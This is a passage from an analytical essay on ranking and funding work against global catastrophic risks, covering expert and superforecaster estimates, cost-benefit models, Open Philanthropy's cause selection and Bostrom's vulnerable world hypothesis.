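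| Tournament, 2022 | Experts in each field (median) | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | AI 3%, engineered pathogens 1%, nuclear war 0.55% |

Ord, the superforecasters and the experts all rank AI as the most likely cause of the worst outcomes, although their estimates for AI differ by a factor of up to 26. Part of that gap exists because Ord was estimating the risk of more outcomes over a longer period. They disagree about which risk comes second. Ord chose engineered pathogens, which he thought 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters chose nuclear war and thought it about seven times as dangerous as engineered pathogens.

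Which risk ranks first depends on the size of the disaster. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4% for nuclear war, 2.1% for AI, 1% for natural pathogens and 0.8% for engineered pathogens. A ministry worried about 800 million deaths and a foundation worried about extinction could consult the same forecasters and set different priorities.

The figures for pathogens are the least reliable in the table. The institute's funders feared that a detailed public discussion might give someone harmful ideas, so the organisers asked these questions in separate surveys instead of the main tournament. Only 14 biorisk experts completed the survey before the tournament, and only seven completed the one after it. The experts and superforecasters nearly agreed on natural pathogens. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the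 experts gave a 0.85% chance of catastrophe and the superforecasters 1%. Forecasters could draw on a long history of natural epidemics, but they had no comparable record for AI, where the two groups disagreed most.

### Why discussion did not settle it

Neither side moved the other much in four months of argument, even with money on offer for changing minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found this hard to reconcile with participants carefully weighing evidence. They thought it more likely that participants had looked for support for what they already believed, which is easier when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

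The format may also have kept participants from converging. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies from teammates, by which time the details had faded. Another doubted that long written threads could change anyone's mind on questions this complicated. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The failure to converge is therefore weaker evidence of deep disagreement than it first appears, but the disagreement is real. When the Institute later recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI, the worried ones put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

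The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. In a related survey of the public, asking for the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in how many?") produced answers about a million times lower than asking for a percentage. One of the institute's staff thought the wording would affect experts and superforecasters much less, because the experts already had considered views and the superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could be larger than the gap between the two groups' estimates.

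### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. For three standard tests of language models, the experts had given the actual results probabilities between 21% and 44%, and the superforecasters between 7% and 20%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%.

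Overall, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much from climate technology, and there the experts did worse. They predicted that machines would be capturing 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters predicted 320,000. The true figure was 10,000. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is a good reason for a funder to consult many people rather than one impressive person.

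On AI, the superforecasters did worse than the experts. They had given the actual results on the three language-model tests and the Olympiad an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts had given them 24.6%. The next large batch of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

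Forecasters' mistakes on AI so far were about how fast it would improve, which doesn't show that they were wrong about how much harm it would do. A forecaster can badly misjudge when a model will win a mathematics medal and still be right that the model won't kill anyone. The institute looked for a link between short-run accuracy and long-run views and found essentially none, so a funder can't use the record so far to decide whether to believe 3% or 0.38%.

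Sceptics who have come to expect powerful AI sooner have some reason to raise their estimates of the risk. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when asked to assume that AI able to replace all human labour would arrive by 2070. Under the same assumption, the experts raised their figure from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times higher, so much of the disagreement between the two groups is about what powerful AI would do once it existed.

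A decision-maker can still use forecasts like these to check whether the disagreement would change a funding decision. If a programme looks worthwhile at both 0.38% and 3%, the funder can support it without settling who is right. If it looks worthwhile only at 3%, the funder should recognise that the decision relies on the experts being right.

### Ranking the risks within AI

Newer studies have looked at AI in more detail. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 domains of AI risk in the MIT classification, using three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that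 governments and companies would carry on as they were, and again assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if nothing changed. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21%, followed by concentration of power at 18%. The experts estimated that practical precautions would still leave five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

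These numbers are higher than the tournament's, in which even the AI experts gave only a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but the two studies defined catastrophe very differently. In the Delphi study, a million deaths or $100 billion of damage was enough. The tournament's definition required the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people. A single very expensive cyberattack could meet the Delphi study's definition without coming near the tournament's. When Saeri and colleagues tried a threshold of $10 billion, they found that some AI risks might already be causing that much damage every year.

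The experts' order of priorities is also less firm than the list suggests. On the five-point scale of expected severity, the top five risks all scored between 3.44 and 3.49. The 95% confidence interval is 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 8.9% to 18.1% for false information, in fifth place, so even these two overlap. Assumptions about policy also change the order. The experts gave competition between developers a 17% chance of causing catastrophe if nothing changed, but only 7% with precautions. Environmental harm was still at 12% with precautions, which moved it into the top group. The study best supports a rough division between risks that worried specialists a great deal and risks that worried them somewhat less.

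A funder can't use the study by Saeri and colleagues to judge whether AI is more dangerous than engineered biology. The researchers recruited specialists in AI risk, who they say may be more concerned than other experts, and no matching panel rated viruses or nanotechnology on the same scale. Combining the study's 24 figures would not help either. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, but the categories overlap and the risks are probably correlated. An AI model that helps someone make a bioweapon fits two of the study's categories, and a planner who also kept a separate entry for biology would count it a third time.

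### Comparing risks without probabilities

The US government's main attempt at a comparison largely avoids such numbers. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 called for an assessment of the risks over the next 30 years, with estimates of likelihood where these were "reasonably feasible and credible". *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), produced by the research organisation RAND, covers the six hazards that the Act names (AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes), which don't include nanotechnology.

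Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not organising the assessment around probabilities. The first was lack of evidence. AI is entirely new, the last supereruption was in the distant past, and scientists poorly understand some of the processes behind extreme climate change. Asking experts for numbers in a structured way can sometimes fill such gaps, but they thought it would probably fall short for risks this new or poorly understood. They expected to have little confidence in any estimate of these probabilities for the foreseeable future.

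Willis and colleagues' second reason would apply even if better numbers existed. Supervolcanoes and asteroids are natural processes that follow physical laws. Pandemics, climate change and nuclear war depend on human behaviour that people have observed for decades or centuries. AI catastrophes would come from technology that people are only now building. Willis and colleagues argued that a single probability scale for all six "would submerge more information than it would reveal". The scale would not show, for example, that one 1% estimate was worked out from rock layers and another was guessed by a panel.

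They asked the same questions about each hazard: how it could come about, what it would do, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence is. They measured the damage by deaths, harm to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of basic human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. They gave numerical estimates where the evidence supported them.

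| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | No estimate | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Rising, by an unknown amount |
| Pandemics | No single estimate | Strong that natural ones will increase, little on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising |
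| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good on near-term temperatures, weaker on later decades | Rising |
| Asteroids and comets | Global devastation about once in 10 million years | Geological record and telescope observations | Steady or falling |
| Supervolcanoes | A supereruption about once in 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, weak on timing and global effects | Steady |

The supervolcano frequency in the table is well supported, but even a good frequency needs interpreting. At one supereruption every 15,000 years, about 13 would have occurred since humans first appeared. People survived all of them, so the rate is of little use to a planner estimating the risk of extinction.

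Willis and colleagues then plotted the hazards on a chart of geographic reach against quality of evidence. They plotted natural and intentional pandemics separately, and did the same for AI's effects on existing risks and "unaligned" AGI, which would pursue goals its makers did not intend. They placed both AI and engineered pandemics at the weak end for evidence. They thought advances in AI could transform civilisation everywhere, but that people could so far only describe scenarios in which such AI threatened people. For an engineered pandemic, scientists can model the immediate effects with some confidence, but no one can reliably estimate how likely a terrorist is to make and release a virus.

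The chart is more useful for choosing what kind of work to do than for identifying the worst hazard. Willis and colleagues thought US agencies could start planning with existing tools for well-understood hazards with regional effects, such as small asteroids. They thought poorly understood global hazards first need research, new institutions, and measures that would work in many scenarios. They found technical or logistical options for every hazard except catastrophic AI. They also entered "not applicable" for AI under response and recovery, because they were so unsure how a disaster would unfold. The Singapore Consensus presumably conflicts with that entry, since it makes societal resilience one of its main areas for AI.

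This kind of assessment can sometimes settle an argument that a survey would leave open. Pielke points to how Willis and colleagues assessed climate change. They looked for any published study suggesting that warming could cause a single event that killed a quarter of the population, and found none. They could conclude that this outcome lacked support without estimating its probability. They could not reach a similar conclusion about AI or engineered viruses, where the absence of evidence may only mean that the technology is new.

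Anyone who sets priorities across risks relies on probabilities, even if they leave them out. A foundation that gives half its money to AI and a twentieth to asteroids has taken a view on how likely each disaster is, and if it never writes that view down, outsiders can't easily challenge it. Willis and colleagues also warn against the temptation to prefer the hazards with the best evidence, which would favour asteroids over engineered pandemics simply because astronomers have good telescopes. A sensible compromise is to give a rough probability range for each technology and state what it is based on, so that nobody mistakes a panel's guess for a measured rate.

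## Ranking technologies by what extra funding would achieve

To decide where to spend the next dollar, a funder needs to know more than which technology is most dangerous. Governments may already have paid for all the obvious measures against the largest risk, or nobody may know how to reduce it. There may still be cheap ways to reduce a smaller risk that almost nobody works on.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

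Funders who compare problems in this way usually look at three factors. Importance is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Neglectedness is how little money and labour the problem already receives. Tractability is how much of the problem a given amount of extra work would solve. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, compares global problems on the same factors but calls importance "scale".

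With the right units, the three multiply to give the value of one more dollar:

value of solving the problem × share of it solved by 1% more spending × percentage increase in spending that a dollar buys.

The last term accounts for neglectedness, because an extra dollar is a much larger percentage increase for a field that gets $5 million a year than for one that gets $500 million.

This matters because of diminishing returns. Funders tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of spending solves the same further share of the problem. If a technology carries a risk *R*, receives spending *S* and has tractability *k*, an extra dollar then lowers the risk by

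*k* × *R* / *S*.

The assumption fails for very small budgets. As *S* approaches zero, the value the formula gives to an extra dollar grows without limit, but in practice there may be nobody to hire with that dollar. One safeguard is to assume that every problem already gets at least $1 million a year.

### An invented example

Suppose three technologies, A, B and C, have a 5%, 2% and 0.5% chance of causing a global catastrophe this century. The world spends $500 million a year on making A safer, $200 million on B and $5 million on C. Returns are logarithmic and tractability is equal, so doubling the spending on any of them removes a tenth of its original risk.

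Dividing risk by spending gives 0.01 percentage points per million dollars for A and B, and 0.1 for C. The next dollar therefore does ten times as much good on C as on A or B, although C is the least dangerous of the three. This advantage shrinks as spending on C rises, and disappears at $50 million.

The ten-to-one ratio applies only to the first dollar. Raising C's funding from $5 million to $50 million is a little over three doublings, which would remove about 0.17 percentage points of risk. The same $45 million spent on A would remove about 0.06, so the whole grant would do less than three times as much good on C as on A.

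A foundation with $100 million a year would do best to give C the first $45 million and then divide the other $55 million in proportion to the three risks.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk this century | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Present spending per year | $500 million | $200 million | $5 million |
| Risk per million dollars (percentage points) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Best grant if tractability is equal | $36.7 million | $14.7 million | $48.7 million |
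| Best grant if C is a tenth as tractable | $70.9 million | $28.4 million | $0.7 million |

In the last row, doubling the spending on C removes only a hundredth of its risk. C no longer has an advantage even for the first dollar, and the foundation's best grant to it falls from nearly $49 million to about $700,000, though C is as dangerous and as neglected as before. A foundation in this position should be willing to pay quite a lot to find out how tractable C is before it commits the money.

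### How large the whole budget should be

The three factors help a funder divide a budget but not decide how large it should be. The Future of Humanity Institute's 2014 figure of at least $200 billion a year is one attempt at an upper limit. It is based on a 10% risk per century of losing a tenth of the value of all future output, and comes to about $233 billion before rounding.

Some of those inputs, such as world output, are easy to vary. The brief uses $70 trillion, while *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives about $117 trillion for 2025.

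| Change to the 2014 assumptions | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| None | $233 billion |
| World output of $117 trillion | $390 billion |
| Output grows by 2% a year | $700 billion |
| Discount rate of 7% instead of 3% | $100 billion |
| Catastrophe destroys all future output | $2.3 trillion |
| Risk of 1% per century instead of 10% | $23 billion |

The results differ by a factor of 100, depending mostly on the probability and size of the loss. At a 3% discount rate, losing a tenth of the value of all future output equals losing about three and a half years of world output. That seems a fair guess for a disaster that people recover from, but it is far too low for extinction. The brief also left out risk aversion and everything people value besides income.

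All these figures are for removing the risk completely. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, instead count only the risk that a programme would remove. They propose a ten-year American package that would cost less than $400 billion and include prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

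The world's population will stay below 9 billion in that time, so each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. On average, then, the package would save about 181,500 American lives. At $7 million a life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year leaves

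$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion,

which is still well above the cost. With the inputs they consider more reasonable (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

To defend the estimated risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, they ask readers to imagine a huge number of possible worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. The conclusion depends on this judgement about tractability. On their cautious inputs, the package breaks even if it reduces risk by about 0.06 points. They put the total risk at 1.85% for the decade, so the package would need to remove only about a thirtieth of it to break even. If the true risk is a tenth as large, the package would need to remove about a third, which is much harder to believe.

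Their case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it doesn't depend on predicting anything unprecedented. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the annual chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost.

For AI alone, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reached a far higher figure, concluding that the best policy was to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. His baseline is a 1% risk of extinction from AI over the ten years. He assumed that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a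 full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

That conclusion seems inconsistent with the inputs. A year's GDP is about $85,000 a person. Spending all of it would cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 a person at $10 million a life. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model has people give up consumption for ten years but counts the cost as one year's worth.

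Jones's other main finding, that the best amount to spend depends heavily on tractability, doesn't rely on the 15.8%. If spending were a fifth as effective as in his baseline, the best amount would be zero. He also ran 10 million simulations with varied inputs, and zero was best in a third of them, essentially those where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. Counting the full cost of ten years' spending would raise that share.

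Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculated that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate even a 1% chance of AI catastrophe. Like the $200 billion, this figure is the value of a complete solution, which no one is offering.

### How Open Philanthropy chose its causes

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made this kind of comparison publicly. In 2014 it was still a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and it hoped to commit to a few causes by the end of the year. It expected each commitment to last several years, take up much of at least one employee's time and cost $5 million to $30 million a year.

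The staff began with short investigations of individual risks, then studied the most promising ones in more depth. They judged each risk by its importance, its tractability and its "crowdedness", the opposite of neglectedness. In June 2014, Berger explained what they had found by then in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*.

| Candidate | Danger | Existing effort | Position in June 2014 |
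|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | About a 1 in 100,000 chance of a global catastrophe in the next century from those not yet tracked | NASA had tracked 93% of the large ones | Low |
| Volcanoes | Under 1% per century for an eruption that causes major crop failures | Little philanthropic money | Low, because nobody could predict or prevent an eruption |
| Antibiotic resistance | Serious for public health, but civilisation managed without antibiotics until about 1940 | Others likely to act as it worsened | Low |
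| Geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids | Disputed, from a years-long global blackout to regional power cuts | Little philanthropic money | Needed more study |
| Nuclear weapons | Among the most extreme | Tens of millions of dollars a year from philanthropists | More crowded than the leaders |
| Biosecurity | Natural pandemics now, engineered ones later | About $5 billion from the US government in 2012, but very little from foundations | First |
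| Geoengineering | Conflict between countries, though research might also help in a climate emergency | About $10 million a year worldwide | Second |
| AI | Possibly extreme, but most AI researchers were not worried | Very little philanthropic money | Third, with staff divided |

The table shows that how crowded a field looks depends heavily on whose spending a funder counts. If Berger had treated the government's $5 billion like any other money, biosecurity would have looked about 500 times more crowded than geoengineering. He gave more weight to the lack of foundation funding, because a philanthropist might influence how the government spent a much larger sum. That view is reasonable, but it concerns tractability as much as neglectedness.

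Berger and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder, disagreed about how to interpret the neglect of AI risk. Berger was inclined to defer to the majority of AI researchers, who did not see the rapid development of powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk. But he had never seen credible researchers defend that view in a rigorous public assessment, and thought it might be worth funding one. Karnofsky was considerably keener on the cause. He guessed that so few people worked on it because nobody had got round to it, rather than because they had good reason to wait, and he thought the stakes justified work even with a fairly low probability of making a difference.

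In October, Karnofsky (2014) again named biosecurity and geoengineering as the top contenders in *Update on Open Philanthropy Project*, and listed AI among the causes still under investigation. Then the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference on AI, which two people attended for Open Philanthropy. An open letter after the conference convinced its staff that many relevant experts thought AI carried real risks and that useful preparatory research was possible. Elon Musk then committed $10 million to fund such research.

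The letter made AI look more important and more tractable, but Musk's money made it less neglected. Open Philanthropy came to see AI as highly important and worth funding, though its staff were unsure how to judge how crowded the field was and arranged to follow what the new money paid for.

In early 2015, biosecurity was the top priority. The staff considered it the most threatening risk on the list, with the possible exception of AI, and were fairly convinced there were real opportunities to improve preparedness. Some measures would help against both natural and engineered pandemics, so a funder could see results within a few years while reducing a longer-term danger. The field was also large and complicated enough to need a full-time specialist.

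The next group included AI, geoengineering, geomagnetic storms, and work that would address several risks at once. Geoengineering had so few researchers that a specialist might have had to persuade people to enter the field before there was anyone to fund, and the staff doubted that this was wise. By then they had also completed a short investigation of atomically precise manufacturing. In 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority alongside biosecurity.

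The staff used the scores to narrow the list of causes, then made much of the remaining choice on practical grounds. They had planned to commit to a few causes, but decided instead to keep a longer list and make a large grant or full-time hire wherever they found an outstanding opportunity. In effect, they judged tractability by the people and projects they could find, which is more reliable than scoring a whole field in the abstract.

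### Objections to the method

Critics can fairly say that the factors are mostly guesses. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) shows how widely such guesses can vary. It estimates the risk of human extinction from bioweapons in three ways, using the 2008 Oxford survey, a study of accidents with dangerous pathogens, and an extrapolation from the statistical pattern of deaths in past attacks and wars. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that spending $250 billion on health systems over a century would lower the risk by 1%, and that extinction would mean the loss of about 10¹⁶ years of life. Saving one year of life would then cost between 12 cents and $1,600, depending on the risk estimate.

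They reply that such estimates are useful for comparing orders of magnitude. Preventing smaller biological attacks would cost at least $250,000 per year of life saved, which is more than preventing extinction would cost on any of the three estimates.

This reply works only when the gap is wide enough. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discounted future benefits at 5% a year, the survey still gave a cost of $1,300 to $52,000, but the other two methods gave at least $190,000. Rich countries typically regard anything under $100,000 as reasonable for health care. A health ministry that discounts the future therefore has to decide which estimate to believe, while someone who counts future generations equally can ignore the differences.

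The factors also depend on one another. A comment under *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* gives the example of a drug that costs $1 billion to develop. Another $100 million may achieve nothing if the project has only $100 million, but may complete it if the project already has $900 million. More money has made the problem more tractable, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. A funder can account for this by estimating tractability at the current level of spending and updating the estimate when spending changes. For a project with a known funding threshold, it is better to estimate whether total funding will reach it than to use the formula.

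The value of preventing one disaster can also depend on whether people prevent another. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, imagine two disasters that are certain to happen, each of which would halve future consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, now and later. People would give up 40% to prevent one disaster while the other still threatened, so each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Once they had paid to prevent one, they would give up only 33% of what remained to prevent the other, which is less than it costs, so they do best to prevent exactly one.

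Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three disasters in which the project with by far the best ratio of benefit to cost should be left out. They also applied their method to rough figures for seven real threats. At a moderate level of risk aversion, it was best to prevent five of them and accept the risk of earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. At a higher level, it was best to prevent the climate catastrophe, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

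These results depend on the projects being large, individually or together, compared with the economy. A foundation with $100 million a year can ignore them. Even Shulman and Thornley's package would cost only about 0.14% of American GDP a year. The objection is much more serious for anyone who proposes spending a tenth of national income on AI and adding a similar programme for engineered viruses.

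A third complaint is that the method favours whatever is easy to measure. Open Philanthropy's choices are evidence against this. Its staff decided not to prioritise asteroids, even though they had excellent figures for them. They later chose AI, although Berger had thought it difficult or impossible to make confident forecasts about it.

Governments may find the bias harder to avoid, because their cost-benefit rules require a number for everything. Shulman and Thornley itemise $320 billion of spending. About $300 billion of it would go to biology, where they could draw on a White House budget request and a costed plan for wastewater monitoring. For AI they allowed a round figure of up to $10 billion, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk in their calculation. They also calculated a single benefit-cost ratio for the whole package, which can't show whether the last dollar spent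 on biology would have done more good in AI.

The bias can also come from the spending figures. Current spending is the easiest of the three factors to look up and can differ between fields by a factor of 1,000. Tractability is usually a guess, and cautious people keep their guesses close together. The ranking then tends to follow neglectedness, as it did for technology C before anyone asked whether extra money would help. Small trial grants are one way to correct this. While Karnofsky's team was still choosing its causes, the foundation Good Ventures made several grants in American policy, largely to see what opportunities each cause offered.

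## Choosing between shared and technology-specific safety work

The formula for the value of an extra dollar scores each technology separately, so it leaves out work that might help with all of them, such as a grain store or a reporting hotline. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) considered such work but reached no view on whether a donor should prefer it to work on individual risks. The funder's staff thought they understood somewhat better what philanthropy could do about individual risks. But they found only a few small organisations doing shared work, with combined budgets of a few million dollars a year, so it was at least neglected.

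### The case for treating the risks as one class

In a 2014 brief, the Future of Humanity Institute grouped four technologies together for the practical reasons that they called for similar assessments and similar policies. These are also reasons to fund shared work. The institute also argued that many of the risks were too poorly understood, or too far off, for anyone to be confident in a policy against one specific outcome, so it recommended learning more and building institutions that could act quickly once a danger became clearer.

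Its seven near-term proposals all apply to the whole class. They include an independent review of the risks, modelled on the Stern Review of the economics of climate change, and a safety culture like the nuclear industry's. Of the nine longer-term proposals, which are meant to prevent or limit actual harm, four each concern a single technology: screening of DNA orders, broad-spectrum drugs and vaccines, early-warning systems for biological threats, and safe virtual environments for testing AI. The case for treating the technologies as a single class therefore weakens once people know enough about the risks to act.

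Another argument is that general competence carries over from one danger to the next. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a civilisation that deals well with pandemics and nuclear weapons will have more resources, better coordination and better foresight when a threat of extinction appears. This is plausible for coordination between governments, though experience with containing epidemics may not help anyone contain an AI system.

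Making one technology safe is worthwhile even if others remain dangerous, provided the other risks are modest. In the earlier example, technologies A, B and C have risks of 5%, 2% and 0.5%. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three catastrophes is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.995, or 92.6%. Making A perfectly safe raises it to 97.5%. Some people argue that making one technology safe is pointless if another destroys civilisation anyway, but this holds only if the other dangers are close to certain. If they had a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, making A safe would raise the chance of survival only from 9.5% to 10%.

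### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom describes how drawing one might become close to certain in the long run. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he puts down to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot un-invent a technology, so nobody could put a black ball back.

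Bostrom's main illustration is the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only some glass, some metal and a battery. Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. Even if he had succeeded, someone else would have made the same discovery. No government could have confiscated all the glass and metal, and sooner or later people would have started destroying cities.

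The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this condition by three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are highly illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
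- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today) or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The hypothesis is therefore about global catastrophe, with extinction as the extreme case. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

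He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | Example | Who does the damage | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make at home | A few people who want mass destruction | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Nuclear arsenals that an enemy can wipe out by striking first | Powerful states with strong reasons to attack | Global governance |
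| 2b | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Huge numbers of people, each doing slight damage | Global governance, with each state enforcing the rules |
| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Well-meaning people who miss a hidden danger | Caution, if everyone with access is cautious |

Very different technologies can create the same type of vulnerability. Bostrom suggests that biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing, swarms of armed drones or AI might create a new reason to strike first. His argument supports shared work because, if the danger depends on who can act and what they want, the same institutions might control it whatever the technology.

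Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe and finds two of them unpromising. Stopping all invention is unrealistic, and permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives would do little against easily made weapons. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and could do it, there would be about 8,000 of them, and halving that number would still leave 4,000. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon could devastate civilisation in the hands of one person or only in the hands of thousands, so halving the number would help only in a narrow range of cases. Bostrom guesses that it would reduce the risk by 5% or 10%.

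That leaves policing and global governance. To show what extremely effective policing might involve, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software checks the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send police. At $140 a person each year, the system would cost just under 1% of world output. Global governance would mean an institution that could make every state comply, for example by ordering states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and then inspecting to confirm that they had. Preventing some dangers would require both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others.

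Bostrom also argues that once a black ball appears, it may be too late to start preparing. A laboratory might publish a result and a blogger might explain a week later how to turn it into a weapon, but a surveillance system would take years to build. He therefore discusses building the system in advance and keeping it mostly switched off. International agreement could take even longer. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament.

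### Objections to surveillance and global governance

Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion and push people into conformity. He also warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, that government might never allow anyone to replace it. A permanent world dictatorship would arguably count as an existential catastrophe, so his remedy could reduce one existential risk while increasing another. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system, but leaves open how well this would work in practice. He treats the hypothesis as one reason for stronger policing and governance, with a weight roughly proportional to the probability that it is true, but he doesn't estimate that probability.

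Bostrom's critics sometimes miss these conditions. A commenter under *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if someone discovers a biological weapon that could kill billions in a single use. That is mostly fair, though Bostrom's own summary is a little broader. He writes there that a general capacity to deal with inventions that put mass destruction in anyone's hands would need real-time surveillance of the whole world.

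The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), doubted that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He wrote that many people believe this about guns, germs or computers, but that he had yet to see a data series showing it for any of them. He quoted Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who had looked at an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but per dollar an AK-47 was about as lethal as a nuclear weapon, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

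This is good evidence against a gradual increase in danger, but weaker evidence against the hypothesis, which could come true through a single discovery that earlier trends gave no sign of. Hanson also worried that extreme and unlikely scenarios are a bad basis for policy, since people can imagine equally extreme scenarios in which stronger government causes the disaster. This objection is harder to answer because neither side has probabilities to compare.

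The urn metaphor may also make invention look more random than it is. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that researchers map how technologies depend on one another and identify the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. He compares this to taking a broken car to a mechanic who knows which parts tend to fail, instead of monitoring every part. Mirror life shows that this can work at least sometimes, because biologists identified the danger before anyone could make a mirror organism.

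Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule would make more people want to destroy civilisation. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. A fictional character is weak evidence for a claim about policy. The effect may also be small. If halving the number of such people would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, as Bostrom guesses, doubling the number should raise the risk by about the same amount.

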